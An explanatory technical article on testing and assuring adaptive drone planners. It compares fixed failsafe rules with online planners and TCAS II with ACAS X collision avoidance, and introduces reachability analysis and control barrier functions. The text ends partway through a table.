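# Testing and assuring the behaviour of adaptive drone planning systems

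## What an adaptive drone planner does and why it is hard to guarantee

An adaptive planner is software that computes a drone's next actions in flight from its current situation and goals. Most drones today use a simpler fixed rule set, in which engineers specify in advance which conditions trigger which actions, such as returning home if the radio link drops. Both use the drone's state, which is the set of quantities that describe the drone and its surroundings at one moment, such as position, speed, battery charge and wind. Because a planner computes its response instead of looking it up, it may produce a flight path that no engineer has ever seen.

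The adaptability that makes these planners attractive also makes them hard to guarantee. Before a drone flies over people, somebody has to show that it will behave acceptably. For a drone that follows a fixed set of rules, engineers can do much of this by reading the rules and testing each one. An adaptive planner has no such rules to check, so engineers have to limit what it can do, prove what they can about it, and look for its failures in simulation and in flight.

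### Layers of decision

"Planner" can mean several programs on the same aircraft. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) separates mission management, which carries out the job, from contingency management, which responds to failures and unexpected events. It divides mission management into four parts. Task planning determines what the drone does at each place and whether a task is still worth attempting. Route planning selects the way between those places, and trajectory planning turns the route into a path the aircraft can physically fly. System automation sets the flaps, flight modes and payload equipment to match. Contingency management runs alongside these four parts and deals with events such as a lost link, a dead engine or a storm.

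Their regional cargo mission shows how the layers interact. A drone carrying cargo from airport A to airport B must cross a motorway and avoid no-fly zones, and it may land at an alternate airport, C, if something goes wrong. Then an accident on the motorway brings in rescue helicopters, and the crossing closes. The trajectory planner can adjust the path slightly, and the route planner can look for another crossing, though this uses more energy. If neither finds a way through, the decision moves up to the task level, where the options are to wait, abandon the delivery and return to A, or divert to C. Waiting also uses energy, and if the drone waits too long, it can no longer reach C.

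Nagarajan and colleagues call a change of goals a strategic response and an immediate manoeuvre a tactical one. They require a drone to manage both when its surroundings change (weather, traffic, a new no-fly zone), when its own performance changes (link loss, a failing engine) and when it loses a goal (a blocked destination). They describe current contingency procedures as purely tactical. A new mission plan normally comes from a remote pilot, who may lack a reliable link and up-to-date information about the scene. The requirements are based on three imagined missions, and the researchers have not yet built the integrated system they want to flight-test against them.

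### How fixed rules respond

PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a manual page for a widely used open-source autopilot, sets out a typical rule set. If the drone loses its link to the ground station for longer than a set time, it holds its position for a few seconds so that a pilot can step in, then carries out an action the operator chose beforehand, such as returning or landing. In the recommended battery setting, the drone sends a warning at the first of three charge thresholds, returns at the second and lands on the spot at the third. A geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area, triggers its own action once the drone has crossed it. When several rules are triggered at once, the drone takes the most severe action, so it lands if one rule requires a return and another requires a landing.

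Even a short list like this can surprise its users when events combine. The *Plane Failsafe Function* guide for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, explains that if the radio-control signal is lost and a battery failsafe then triggers, the battery failsafe can change the flight mode that the signal-loss failsafe selected.

Fixed rules can also use predictions. PX4, for example, has an optional rule that turns the drone round when the battery's estimated remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get home, including climb, descent, landing and a margin. The rule predicts one quantity, flight time, for one option, returning home, and its response is always the same. If nobody has entered the battery's capacity, the autopilot may have no estimate of remaining flight time, in which case the rule never triggers and gives no warning.

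Engineers usually organise larger rule sets as state machines or behaviour trees. A finite state machine lists a controller's modes (its "states") and the events that move it from one mode to another. *Onboard Decision-Making for Nominal and Contingency sUAS Flight* (Baculi and Ippolito, 2019) describes a five-mode machine from NASA's Ames Research Center. When the link to the ground fails, the drone stays on its planned path and tries to regain contact before heading for an alternate landing site. It keeps trying for 10 seconds in the simulation and for five to ten minutes in real operations. When the link to other drones fails, it flies to the alternate site if that is within 200 m and otherwise lands immediately. The machine handles one contingency at a time, and Baculi and Ippolito left simultaneous contingencies for future work.

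A behaviour tree arranges checks and actions as branches. At every time step the controller runs through the tree from the top, trying each branch in order until it reaches an action to carry out. *Offshore Wind Farm Delivery with Autonomous Drones* (Schopferer, Schitz and colleagues, 2025) uses one for a cargo helicopter. The drone follows its current trajectory as long as a check confirms that the trajectory is good. If the check fails, the drone flies on for a few seconds and then circles while a planner computes a new trajectory. Another tree governs landing, with a limited number of attempts and a go-around whenever the approach drifts out of bounds. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) tested both formats on a mobile robot and found that the robot behaved the same with each, though the tree was easier to maintain as the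 task grew.

Both formats let a checker count the cases. In *Hybrid Autonomy Framework for a Future Mars Science Helicopter*, Di Pierno, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) put a behaviour tree inside each mode of a state machine. Before flight, they check that every mode is reachable and has a path to a final mode. They also injected six kinds of event, such as a critically low battery, into four phases of simulated missions. Across 170 runs, each of the 24 combinations occurred at least five times, and the machine made the correct transition every time. This is strong evidence about the switching logic, but whether an emergency landing ends well also depends on the wind and the ground below, which vary too much to test every combination.

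### How a planner responds

A planner handles the same problems by predicting the outcomes of many possible actions, scoring them and choosing the action with the best score. Dong, Kernot and Liao-McPherson (2026), in *Adaptive Long-range UAV Flight Planning using Monte Carlo Search Trees*, built one for a fixed-wing drone carrying medical supplies between two hospitals in British Columbia.

The prediction comes from a model with five quantities: three coordinates of position, the heading and the energy on board. Given a wind forecast, the model computes where the aircraft will be and how much energy it will have used. The score of a flight is the energy left on arrival, or zero if the flight never reaches its goal. To choose, the planner grows a tree of possible waypoints. It steps down the tree, adds a new waypoint, simulates the rest of the flight to the destination and credits the resulting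 score to every waypoint along that path. Then it starts again from the top. At each fork it takes the branch with the highest value of

Q/N + c √(M/N)

where N is the number of times the search has tried that branch, Q the total score it has earned, M the number of visits to the fork itself and c a constant. The first term favours branches that have done well on average, and the second favours those the search has hardly tried. The drone flies to the first waypoint of the best path, and the planner repeats the exercise from there with the latest forecast.

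In one simulation, the drone took off with no storm in the forecast. After 300 seconds, it received an update showing a front moving inland at 90 km/h, with a growing no-fly area behind it. Although nobody had written a response to storms, the planner discarded its old tree, found a way around in the next planning cycle and improved the route in later cycles, using modestly more energy. The demonstration covers only one simulated storm, and flight trials are still to come.

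An adaptive planner handles the events that trigger rules in PX4 differently. A closed area is a constraint that rules out any path entering it, so the planner can act on a boundary long before the drone gets there. Battery charge affects a plan's score, which can also reward other things. For example, Nagarajan and colleagues would rank a plan with one more reachable landing site above an otherwise equal plan. Link loss is harder to treat as either a constraint or part of the score. They argue that losing contact with the operator need not be critical for a highly autonomous drone, but the drone still needs weather and airspace information from outside unless its own sensors can supply it.

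Drones often combine a planner with rules. In the system of Schopferer and colleagues, a fixed tree determines when to call the planner and what the drone does in the meantime, and all contingency procedures are set before takeoff.

### Three things called adaptive

Writers on drones use "adaptive" for arrangements that need quite different evidence.

The most common kind of adaptation is replanning in flight with an unchanged algorithm, as in the storm example. *Energy-Aware Wind-Resilient Routing for Truck-Assisted Multi-UAV Delivery under Wind Uncertainty* (2026) uses a simple version as a baseline. Whenever new wind information arrives, the program updates the energy needed for each leg and reruns Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths through a network, to find the route that uses the least energy. Because the program itself does not change, engineers can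 test the exact software before it flies, although they cannot test it on every input.

Elsewhere, "adaptive" describes a drone that follows a policy, a complete mapping from states to actions that a computer has optimised or learned before flight. The usual framework is the Markov decision process. As *A Novel MDP Decomposition Framework for Scalable UAV Mission Planning* (2025) explains, the designer specifies the possible states, the decisions, the probabilities of moving between states and the costs, and the computer derives the best decision for each state. People can read some policies directly. *Fault Tolerant Dynamic Task Assignment for UAV-based Search Teams* (2024) lists the conditions for each decision in its policy, under which the drone goes for service as soon as any fault arises. A learned policy is harder to inspect. In *Towards a Standardized Reinforcement Learning Framework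 for AAM Contingency Management* (2023), the learning program chooses between turning, landing now, taking no action and returning to the assigned route. It has no explicit model of how states follow one another, and learns from simulated flights that end in rewards for landing at suitable sites. In both cases, the drone adapts in flight by taking the action that the policy already assigns to its current state.

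The third usage refers to software that changes its own model or parameters during flight. In a modest example, PX4 estimates remaining flight time from an average current that starts at a preset value and changes during the flight, so the same charge at the same distance from home can trigger a return on one day and not on another. A controller that relearns how the aircraft handles after damage goes much further, and the software in flight is then no longer quite what engineers tested on the ground.

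### What there is to guarantee

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four terms used in checking systems. Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements, and validation assesses whether it meets its users' needs. Validating a model means assessing how well it represents reality. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that the system functions as intended. Certification determines whether the system conforms to a set of criteria or standards for systems of its kind.

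For the medical-delivery drone, verification would include checking that the planner never issues a path that enters a no-fly zone. Model validation would test whether a real aircraft in real wind uses energy as the five-quantity model predicts. If those predictions are wrong, the drone could run out of battery over the mountains even if every path avoids the no-fly zones.

Adaptive planners also need a different kind of requirement. A requirement on a rule set can specify the response, such as landing when the battery falls below a given charge, whereas a requirement on a planner has to specify a property that every response must have, such as arriving with a certain amount of energy left. That requirement also has to hold across too many states to list individually.

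### Why a deterministic planner can still surprise

*Determinism and Autonomy in the National Airspace System (NAS)* (Neidhoefer, Gibson and colleagues, 2007) shows why requiring a planner to be deterministic gives less assurance than it seems to. A system has ideal determinism if exactly the same inputs and starting conditions always give exactly the same outputs. It has functional determinism if its outputs repeat when the inputs are the same as far as an observer can measure.

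Their example is a drone that turns right if an obstacle lies at zero degrees or more and left otherwise. It turns right for an obstacle at +0.01° and left for one at −0.01°, so an observer who can measure headings only to within a degree would see it turn opposite ways in seemingly identical encounters. The researchers also ran four simulations of five vehicles converging on a point under a popular avoidance method, with slight noise in the starting positions. The runs looked alike at first but ended in drastically different manoeuvres. A different guidance method gave repeatable passes under similar noise, so functional determinism is achievable but has to be designed in.

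Fixed rules can also make a drone's behaviour change abruptly. Under Baculi and Ippolito's 200 m rule, a drone at 199 m flies on to its landing site, while a drone at 201 m lands where it is. But a tester can read that threshold and test both sides of it. A planner switches wherever two plans score the same, and that point isn't written down. The planner of Dong and colleagues took the coast under one wind forecast and went inland along the valleys under another. The choice flips somewhere between those forecasts, at a point that depends on the terrain, the battery and every other quantity in the model.

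Random search and limited computing time also make the planner's behaviour harder to guarantee. Dong and colleagues repeated their planning with four random starting biases, and the energy left on arrival stayed between 79.9% and 80.4%, which is reassuring but covers only one mission. In flight, their search runs until the drone reaches its next waypoint, so the amount of searching varies from cycle to cycle, and the chosen path may vary too. Computing times also vary for other methods. *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reports a median of 0.745 seconds and a maximum of 2.65 seconds over 50 replanning runs under different disturbances. Schopferer and colleagues use a monitor to detect when planning overruns its allotted time, after which the drone can hover and plan again.

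How much a late or unexpected decision matters depends on the aircraft's speed and remaining energy. The worked examples use an invented multirotor that cruises at 20 m/s on 800 W. It starts braking 0.5 s after the decision to stop, and then decelerates at 5 m/s². Its battery holds 400 Wh of usable energy, including a 40 Wh reserve that no plan may count on spending.

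## Fixed rules and optimised decisions compared in collision avoidance

Engineers have built aircraft collision avoidance systems of both kinds, one using fixed rules and one using optimised decisions, and measured their performance in the same simulated encounters. Both systems track nearby aircraft, known as intruders, and when a collision looks likely they give the pilot an instruction, called an advisory, such as "climb" or "level off". The older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), chooses advisories by fixed rules, and regulators worldwide require it on large airliners. Its intended successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), calculates an expected penalty for each possible advisory and issues the one with the lowest.

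### How TCAS II chooses an advisory

*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes the rules TCAS follows. TCAS first estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest by dividing the distance between them by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. This in effect assumes that both will keep their current course and speed. An intruder 9 km away and closing at 400 m/s is therefore 22.5 seconds away. TCAS also divides the height difference by the vertical closing speed to estimate the time until the two reach the same altitude. A slowly closing intruder can get very near before the estimated time to closest approach becomes short, so TCAS also computes a reduced time, which is roughly the time until the intruder enters a protective sphere around the aircraft.

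The intruder counts as a threat only if it meets two conditions. The reduced time must be below a threshold that grows with altitude, and the two aircraft must be expected to come too close vertically. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) gives the time threshold as typically 25 to 30 seconds. Further rules screen out intruders that will pass well to one side.

TCAS then chooses between up and down by projecting a standard climb and a standard descent. In each projection, the pilot does nothing for five seconds, then accelerates at 0.25 g to a vertical speed of 1,500 ft per minute (7.6 m/s). Over 22.5 seconds, either manoeuvre moves an aircraft that starts in level flight about 120 m vertically. If the intruder is flying level 50 m above, a descent gives about 170 m of separation, while a climb through the intruder's altitude gives only about 70 m. TCAS normally chooses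 the direction that avoids crossing altitudes if it gives the required separation, and otherwise the direction that gives more separation, so here it chooses the descent.

Finally, TCAS selects the weakest advisory in that direction that still achieves the required separation. Suppose the requirement is 400 ft (122 m). Telling the pilot not to climb would leave the gap at 50 m, so TCAS tells the pilot to descend. If the intruder had been 130 m above, "do not climb" would have been enough. TCAS repeats the calculation as the encounter develops and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its advisory.

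An engineer can follow all of this by hand. But the rules rely on a single predicted future, so they can work badly when the pilots do something else. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a factor in the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, where the pilots of one aircraft followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory.

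### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

ACAS X can issue the same advisories to an airliner, but its designers replaced the rules with a policy that a computer derives from a Markov decision process. For vertical advisories, the state consists of five quantities: the height difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The actions are the possible advisories and the option of issuing none. In the probability model, the intruder accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay, so the calculation covers many possible futures. The model assigns a large penalty to a collision and a smaller one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

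The best action satisfies the Bellman equation:

J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

Here J(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in that state, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′ at the next time step. The sum runs over all possible next states. The equation sets J(s) equal to the immediate cost of the best action plus the average of J over the states that action could lead to, weighted by their probabilities.

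In a simplified example that ignores later advisories, suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 10 to an alert. In one encounter, the probability of a collision is 0.002 without an alert and 0.0004 with one. The expected penalty is 0.002 × 10,000 = 20 for staying silent and 10 + 0.0004 × 10,000 = 14 for alerting, so the system alerts. In a less dangerous encounter, where the probabilities are 0.0005 and 0.0001, the expected penalties are 5 and 11, so the system stays silent.

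An alert would have made a collision five times less likely in either encounter, but the decision depends on the absolute reduction. An alert is worth its cost only if it lowers the collision probability by more than 10/10,000, or 0.001. This threshold follows from the costs of an alert and a collision, not from a rule written by an engineer, so it changes if either cost does. If the designers doubled the cost of an alert to 20, the system would not issue one in the first encounter either, because the expected cost would be 24 with an alert and 20 without.

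The computer solves the equation before flight by working backwards. It starts when the aircraft pass each other, where the costs are known because each state either is or isn't a collision. From these it calculates the costs one second earlier, and it repeats this step back to the start of the encounter. In a simplified demonstration, Kochenderfer and colleagues divided the five quantities into steps that gave 2.14 million states, and an ordinary desktop computer solved the problem in seconds. The result is a table of the expected cost of every action in every state.

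In flight, ACAS X looks up the cost of each possible action in a precomputed table. Because its sensors are imprecise, it represents the situation as a set of weighted possible states and averages the costs across them. It then adds costs for factors the table leaves out. One suppresses "descend" advisories near the ground. Another coordinates two equipped aircraft. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other adds a large cost to any incompatible action. These added costs work much like fixed rules, so even ACAS X combines optimisation with conditions engineers wrote by hand.

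Some of the resulting behaviour looks wrong at first. In the last seconds before a collision, the table can recommend no alert, because the pilot would respond too late and the alert would only add a penalty. When two aircraft are flying level at almost the same altitude, it may be best to wait until it is clearer which will end up higher. A reviewer who finds a gap like this in a rule set can ask the author what the rule was for. In an optimised table, the explanation lies in the probabilities and penalties, and Kochenderfer and colleagues warned that engineers might not be able to understand the finished logic directly. They concluded that the safety community would need confidence in the method that generates it.

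ACAS X also has to compromise in encounters with several intruders, because a table covering every combination of three or four aircraft would be far too large. It looks up each intruder separately, finds the worst expected result of each action across the intruders, and picks the action whose worst result is least bad. TCAS handles these encounters with more hand-written rules, and it does not solve the joint problem exactly either.

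### What the comparisons found

The standard safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision when an avoidance system is used divided by the probability without it. In a near collision, two aircraft come within 100 ft (30 m) of each other vertically and 500 ft (150 m) horizontally. A risk ratio of 4% means four near collisions for every hundred that would happen without the system. The ratio depends heavily on how the other aircraft is equipped and flown. Katz and colleagues cite earlier modelling in which TCAS cut the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and about 62 when both did and both pilots complied.

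Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, reported the first large comparison, using a prototype of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. They estimated safety from millions of simulated encounters drawn from a statistical model of nine months of US radar data. They also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy areas to see how often the systems would disturb normal traffic. Both systems received the same trajectories and used the same kind of sensor data.

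The first version of the optimised logic produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS and 54% more advisories to cross the intruder's altitude. In one encounter it reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite, which in effect added a rule against second reversals. After nine rounds of changes over fifteen months, ACAS X issued fewer reversals and crossings than TCAS, and 28% fewer of the disruptive advisories that require a climb or descent. The paper reports a 59% reduction in all alerts in its abstract and results table, but 50% in one passage.

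That experience shows that optimisation finds the best behaviour only for the stated costs. The team discovered what those costs had left out by examining encounters, some of them one at a time. The researchers worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which was developing ACAS X, and they measured their final version on much the same data they had used to tune it.

A later evaluation by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, is therefore a valuable check. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares a later version of ACAS Xa with TCAS version 7.1, using an encounter model built from 12 million flight hours of European radar data.

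| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, US encounters (Holland and colleagues) | 3.60% | 1.48% |
| Risk ratio, European encounters (EUROCONTROL) | 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
| European encounters, both aircraft equipped, one pilot ignoring the advisory | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| European encounters, both aircraft equipped, 5,000 to 13,500 ft | 0.36% | 0.40–0.46% |
| Advisories in 12 million European flight hours | 1,624 | 638 |

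The ranges for ACAS X depend on whether the intruder broadcasts its own position. Both evaluations found ACAS X safer overall, and the European data support a cut in alerts of about 60%. But the safety gain was much smaller in Europe, at 16–24% compared with 59% in the United States. The evaluations used different traffic models and different versions of ACAS X, so the gap has no single explanation. It shows that a risk ratio depends on the encounters tested as well as the system, and that a good result in one airspace may not carry over in full to another.

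TCAS did slightly better than ACAS X, by at most 0.1 percentage points, in one altitude band when both aircraft carried a system and both pilots followed the advisories. EUROCONTROL traced the difference to vertical chases, in which both aircraft are climbing or both are descending and an advisory occasionally causes a near collision. ACAS X does better when a pilot ignores an advisory, and EUROCONTROL calculated that this outweighs the disadvantage if more than one pilot in 18 does so.

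ACAS X also gave a corrective advisory in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. In the encounters without an alert, the aircraft were converging very slowly, and the safety simulations showed no resulting harm. A regulator who required an alert in every very close encounter would have rejected the system with the lower overall risk. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa, with training material to explain the missing alerts and focused monitoring once it entered service.

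### How rules interact

TCAS also shows that reading and testing each rule separately is not enough to assure a rule set. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, by 2010 the reasons for some of its rules had been lost, and a correction to one part had caused unexpected effects in others.

The best-documented case is the move from version 7.0 to version 7.1, which Holland and colleagues say took nearly six years for a small number of changes. Version 7.0 could be slow to reverse an advisory when the other pilot was not following theirs, and its instruction "adjust vertical speed" led some pilots to adjust the wrong way. FlightGlobal reported an analysis that put the resulting risk at one mid-air collision every three years in European airspace, more than 25 times the tolerable rate. For version 7.1, engineers revised the reversal rules and replaced "adjust vertical speed" with "level off".

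Chludzinski checked the changes on about 8.4 million simulated encounters. When one pilot ignored the advisory, version 7.1 prevented 648 near collisions that version 7.0 had allowed, but created 40 new ones. Against intruders without TCAS, it prevented 223 and created 18. When both pilots obeyed, it prevented none and created 23. Testers had designed the encounters to push TCAS to its limits, so these counts are a poor guide to how often such events would occur in real traffic. They do show that changes that clearly helped in some encounters made others slightly worse.

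Most of the 23 new failures involved an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 ft per minute that received an advisory to go the other way. While it was changing direction, both aircraft were still moving the same way vertically. This triggered the new reversal rule, which engineers had written for aircraft whose pilots were ignoring advisories, even though both pilots were complying. Elsewhere, the change to "level off" shifted a later advisory by one second, which was enough to cause a near collision in 13 borderline encounters. The designers withdrew a further correction to the reversal rules after early tests showed that it reduced performance when both pilots complied.

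The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of triggers. Ten independent triggers, each either active or inactive, allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and an eleventh doubles the total. Order can matter too, as it does in ArduPilot when a battery failsafe follows a loss of radio signal, and ten triggers can occur in more than 3.6 million orders. A simple priority rule helps a great deal. PX4 takes the most severe action that its active rules require, so a tester can work out its response to any combination in advance. But the tester still has to check whether that response is safe in each situation where the combination might occur.

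Optimisation makes interactions easier to manage but does not remove them. In early versions of ACAS X, the overall alert rate fell but the number of disruptive climbs and descents rose. The final version strengthened its advisories 6% more often than TCAS because it tended to start with a milder one. But when engineers change a cost, the computer recalculates the whole table, so they do not have to find and repair each affected rule by hand.

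Comparing the fifteen months of tuning with the six years that version 7.1 took would be misleading, because the tuning produced a prototype, while the work on version 7.1 included validating a change to a system already in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on ACAS X in 2009, and the first standard for ACAS Xa appeared in 2018. These histories suggest that optimised logic is quicker to adjust, but do not show that approval is faster.

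### The versions for drones

ACAS Xu is the version for larger drones and ACAS sXu the one for smaller drones. Many drones cannot climb or descend as fast as an airliner, so both versions use gentler vertical advisories and add horizontal ones, which specify a rate of turn. Katz and colleagues explain that the table for horizontal advisories needs different state variables: the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

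Horizontal advisories are also harder to coordinate than vertical ones. If one aircraft climbs, the other should descend. But two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, for example each to its own right, while an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way. When their paths cross at an angle, the best pairing is less clear. ACAS Xu therefore has a second optimised table just to choose the message it sends to the other aircraft.

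Drones also need different sensors. Sagetech's *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report* explains that TCAS and some versions of ACAS X rely on directional antennas, which are difficult to fit on drones. Some intruders, such as gliders, may carry no transponder, so a drone may need radar or cameras to detect them. After a conflict, an airliner's pilot steers back to the original route, but a drone may need software to do this without causing another conflict. Katz and colleagues describe this as an area of continuing work.

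Approval of ACAS Xu is well advanced but incomplete. *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)*, published by the US standards organisation RTCA (2020), runs to 1,935 pages and includes a full description of the algorithm, so every manufacturer implements the same logic. On 26 February 2026 the FAA (2026) signed a technical standard order, TSO-C211a, that covers this standard and sets out what manufacturers' equipment must achieve. Unmanned Airspace reports that a companion order on airborne radar includes a class of radar designed to support ACAS Xu. Guidance on approving such systems for installation in a drone will take longer, and in a list from June the FAA (2026) estimated that it would complete the circular in June 2028. The FAA also lists the standard for ACAS Xr, which extends the system to helicopters, as still in preparation.

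The status of ACAS sXu is less settled. RTCA has published a standard for it, DO-396, but the FAA's June list shows no pending action on it. EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2024) announces an industry assessment of whether sXu could be used in the European Union, including in U-space, the European framework for managing drone traffic. ASTM (2023), another standards organisation, named sXu as the intended reference design for its specification on detecting and avoiding aircraft.

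The revised specification from ASTM (2025) sets safety thresholds for encounters between drones and crewed aircraft without requiring a particular design. For encounters between two drones, it adopts the sXu standard's definition of a near collision, which uses a smaller volume, and leaves the thresholds for later. Two small drones can safely pass at distances that would be too close for airliners, so a risk ratio based on the smaller volume is not directly comparable with the airliner figures.

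### What a table allows that a plan computed in flight does not

ACAS X shows that an optimised system can outperform a mature rule set and gain regulators' acceptance. But its table is set before flight and does not change during it, so every aircraft with the same version carries the same numbers. Engineers can plot sections through the table to see where the advice changes, run the exact table through millions of encounters, and compare two versions entry by entry. Researchers have also used automated searches to find failures in ACAS X, and have proved properties of the system and of neural networks that compress its tables.

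When a drone computes its plan in flight, there is no such object to examine. The medical-delivery planner, for example, discards its search tree when a new forecast arrives. Kochenderfer and colleagues likewise distinguish between solving a problem offline for all states and solving it online for the current one. The online method needs far more computing during the flight and looks ahead only a limited time.

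Collision avoidance also suits a table unusually well because an encounter lasts about a minute and the system chooses from a short list of actions using a few quantities. A delivery planner has to consider terrain, weather, battery charge and closed airspace over a whole flight. The simplified demonstration has 2.14 million states. Adding battery charge, wind speed and wind direction, with 20 values each, would multiply that number by 8,000, to about 17 billion.

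Kochenderfer and colleagues mention combining the two methods by running an online planner on a sample of states before flight and fitting a fixed policy to its outputs. Engineers could then examine the policy much as they examine the ACAS X table, but they would also have to check how closely it matches the planner between the sampled states. A drone using the policy could no longer work out a new response to a situation outside the sample.

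## Safety criteria that depend on the state of the aircraft

The simplest safety requirement that engineers can set for a planner is a fixed limit, such as "stay 50 m from buildings". But the distance a drone needs depends on how fast it is approaching. If the drone takes τ seconds to react and then decelerates at a, stopping from speed v takes a distance of

vτ + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance the drone covers before it starts braking, and the second is the braking distance. The example drone has τ = 0.5 s and a = 5 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 10 + 40 = 50 m, and at 10 m/s it needs 5 + 10 = 15 m.

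The 50 m limit is therefore right for only one speed. A drone inspecting a façade at 2 m/s can stop within 1.4 m, but the limit would keep it 50 m away, where its camera may be of little use. At higher speeds the limit is too short. With a 5 m/s tailwind, a drone cruising at 20 m/s through the air approaches the building at 25 m/s and needs 75 m to stop. If it began to react at 50 m, it would hit the wall at about 16 m/s. A planner that uses the formula as its criterion can choose between a slow path close to the building and a fast one further out.

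### Why meeting the limit now is not enough

Engineers usually write such a criterion as a safety function h(x), a number computed from the state x that is zero or positive when the state is acceptable and negative when it is not. Near a wall, the distance d to the wall is a poor choice for h because it ignores speed. If a drone is 10 m from the wall and flying towards it at 20 m/s, d is still positive, but the drone will cover those 10 m in its half-second reaction time and hit the wall at full speed.

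Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that meets the safety limits now, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the drone will keep meeting them. A set of states is forward invariant under a particular controller if a drone that starts in the set never leaves it. A set is control invariant if at least one controller, working within what the drone's motors can do, makes it forward invariant. The largest control-invariant set inside the constraint set is called the viability kernel. If the drone is in a state outside the kernel, no controller can prevent it from eventually violating the safety limits.

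The wall example shows how to find such a set. Leaving out the reaction time to keep the algebra short, let

h = d − v²/(2a)

As the drone approaches the wall, d falls at a rate of v. Under full braking, v falls at a rate of a, so v²/(2a) also falls at a rate of v. Their difference, h, therefore stays constant until the drone stops, at which point h is the distance left. A drone that starts with h ≥ 0 and brakes fully never hits the wall, so the states with h ≥ 0 form a control-invariant set. This is the largest such set because nothing stops the drone faster than full braking. At 10 m and 20 m/s, h is 10 − 40 = −30 m, so the drone would need another 30 m to stop even if it reacted instantly.

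Checking each safety limit separately can miss states in which the drone can meet either limit but not both. For example, a drone may be able to brake for a wall ahead or outrun an aircraft coming up from behind, but it cannot do both at once. The set of states that are safe for both limits together can therefore be smaller than the overlap of the two separate safe sets.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

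For most aircraft nobody can find the safe set with a few lines of algebra. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after a type of differential equation, computes it numerically. Let φ(x) be the margin to the limit at this moment, which in the example is the distance to the wall. The value function is

V(x) = max over controls of [ min over all later times of φ ]

Each way of flying on from state x has a smallest margin that ever occurs, and V(x) is the largest of these. If V(x) is zero or more, at least one way of flying keeps the drone within its limits indefinitely. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 therefore make up the viability kernel.

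A computer can find V by working in short time steps. It starts with V₀(x) = φ(x) and repeats

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min { φ(x), max over u of Vₖ(x′) }

where u is the control the drone applies and x′ is the state it leads to one step later. This resembles the Bellman equation behind ACAS X, but it keeps track of the worst moment instead of adding up costs, and it contains no probabilities.

For a drone 30 m from the wall and approaching at 20 m/s, with one-second steps and no reaction time, the best option is to brake fully. This would take it 17.5 m closer in the first second, then 12.5 m, 7.5 m and 2.5 m. The computed value therefore falls from 30 m to 12.5, 0, −7.5 and finally −10 m, where it stays because the drone would have stopped. A check that looked only two seconds ahead would have passed this state. The final value matches the formula (30 − 40 = −10).

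As the time steps shrink, the recursion becomes a differential equation:

min { φ(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x, u) } = 0

Here f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes under control u, ∇V is the slope of V in each direction, and V equals φ at the end of the period considered. At least one of the two terms must be zero. The first term is zero when the worst moment is now. If the worst moment lies ahead, the second term is zero and V stays constant along the best path. To allow for wind, engineers replace "max over u" with "max over u of the min over w", where w is any gust within an assumed range. The resulting set is safe against the worst gust in that range.

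The method is thorough but needs a lot of memory, because the computer has to store V on a grid of states. With 100 values for each quantity, the wall problem needs 10,000 grid points. Three coordinates of position and three of velocity need 10¹², and adding the drone's orientation and rotation rates brings the total to 10²⁴. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, conclude that this growth makes the method impractical for systems with many dimensions, despite progress in solving the equations. Engineers can still use the method on simplified models, but they then have to show that the real drone follows the simplified model closely enough.

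### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the grid. The designer supplies h, and the drone checks one inequality at its current state:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. A common choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. The drone may reduce its margin quickly while the margin is large, but only slowly as it shrinks. At h = 0 the right-hand side is zero, so h must not fall. Even if the drone always reduces its margin as fast as the condition permits, the margin at time t is h(0)e^(−γt), which approaches zero without ever becoming negative.

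In the wall example, let u be the drone's acceleration towards the wall, with braking as a negative value. Then dh/dt = −v − vu/a, and the condition becomes

u ≤ (a/v)(γh − v)

With γ = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the inequality gives these limits:

| Distance to wall | h | Acceleration the condition allows |
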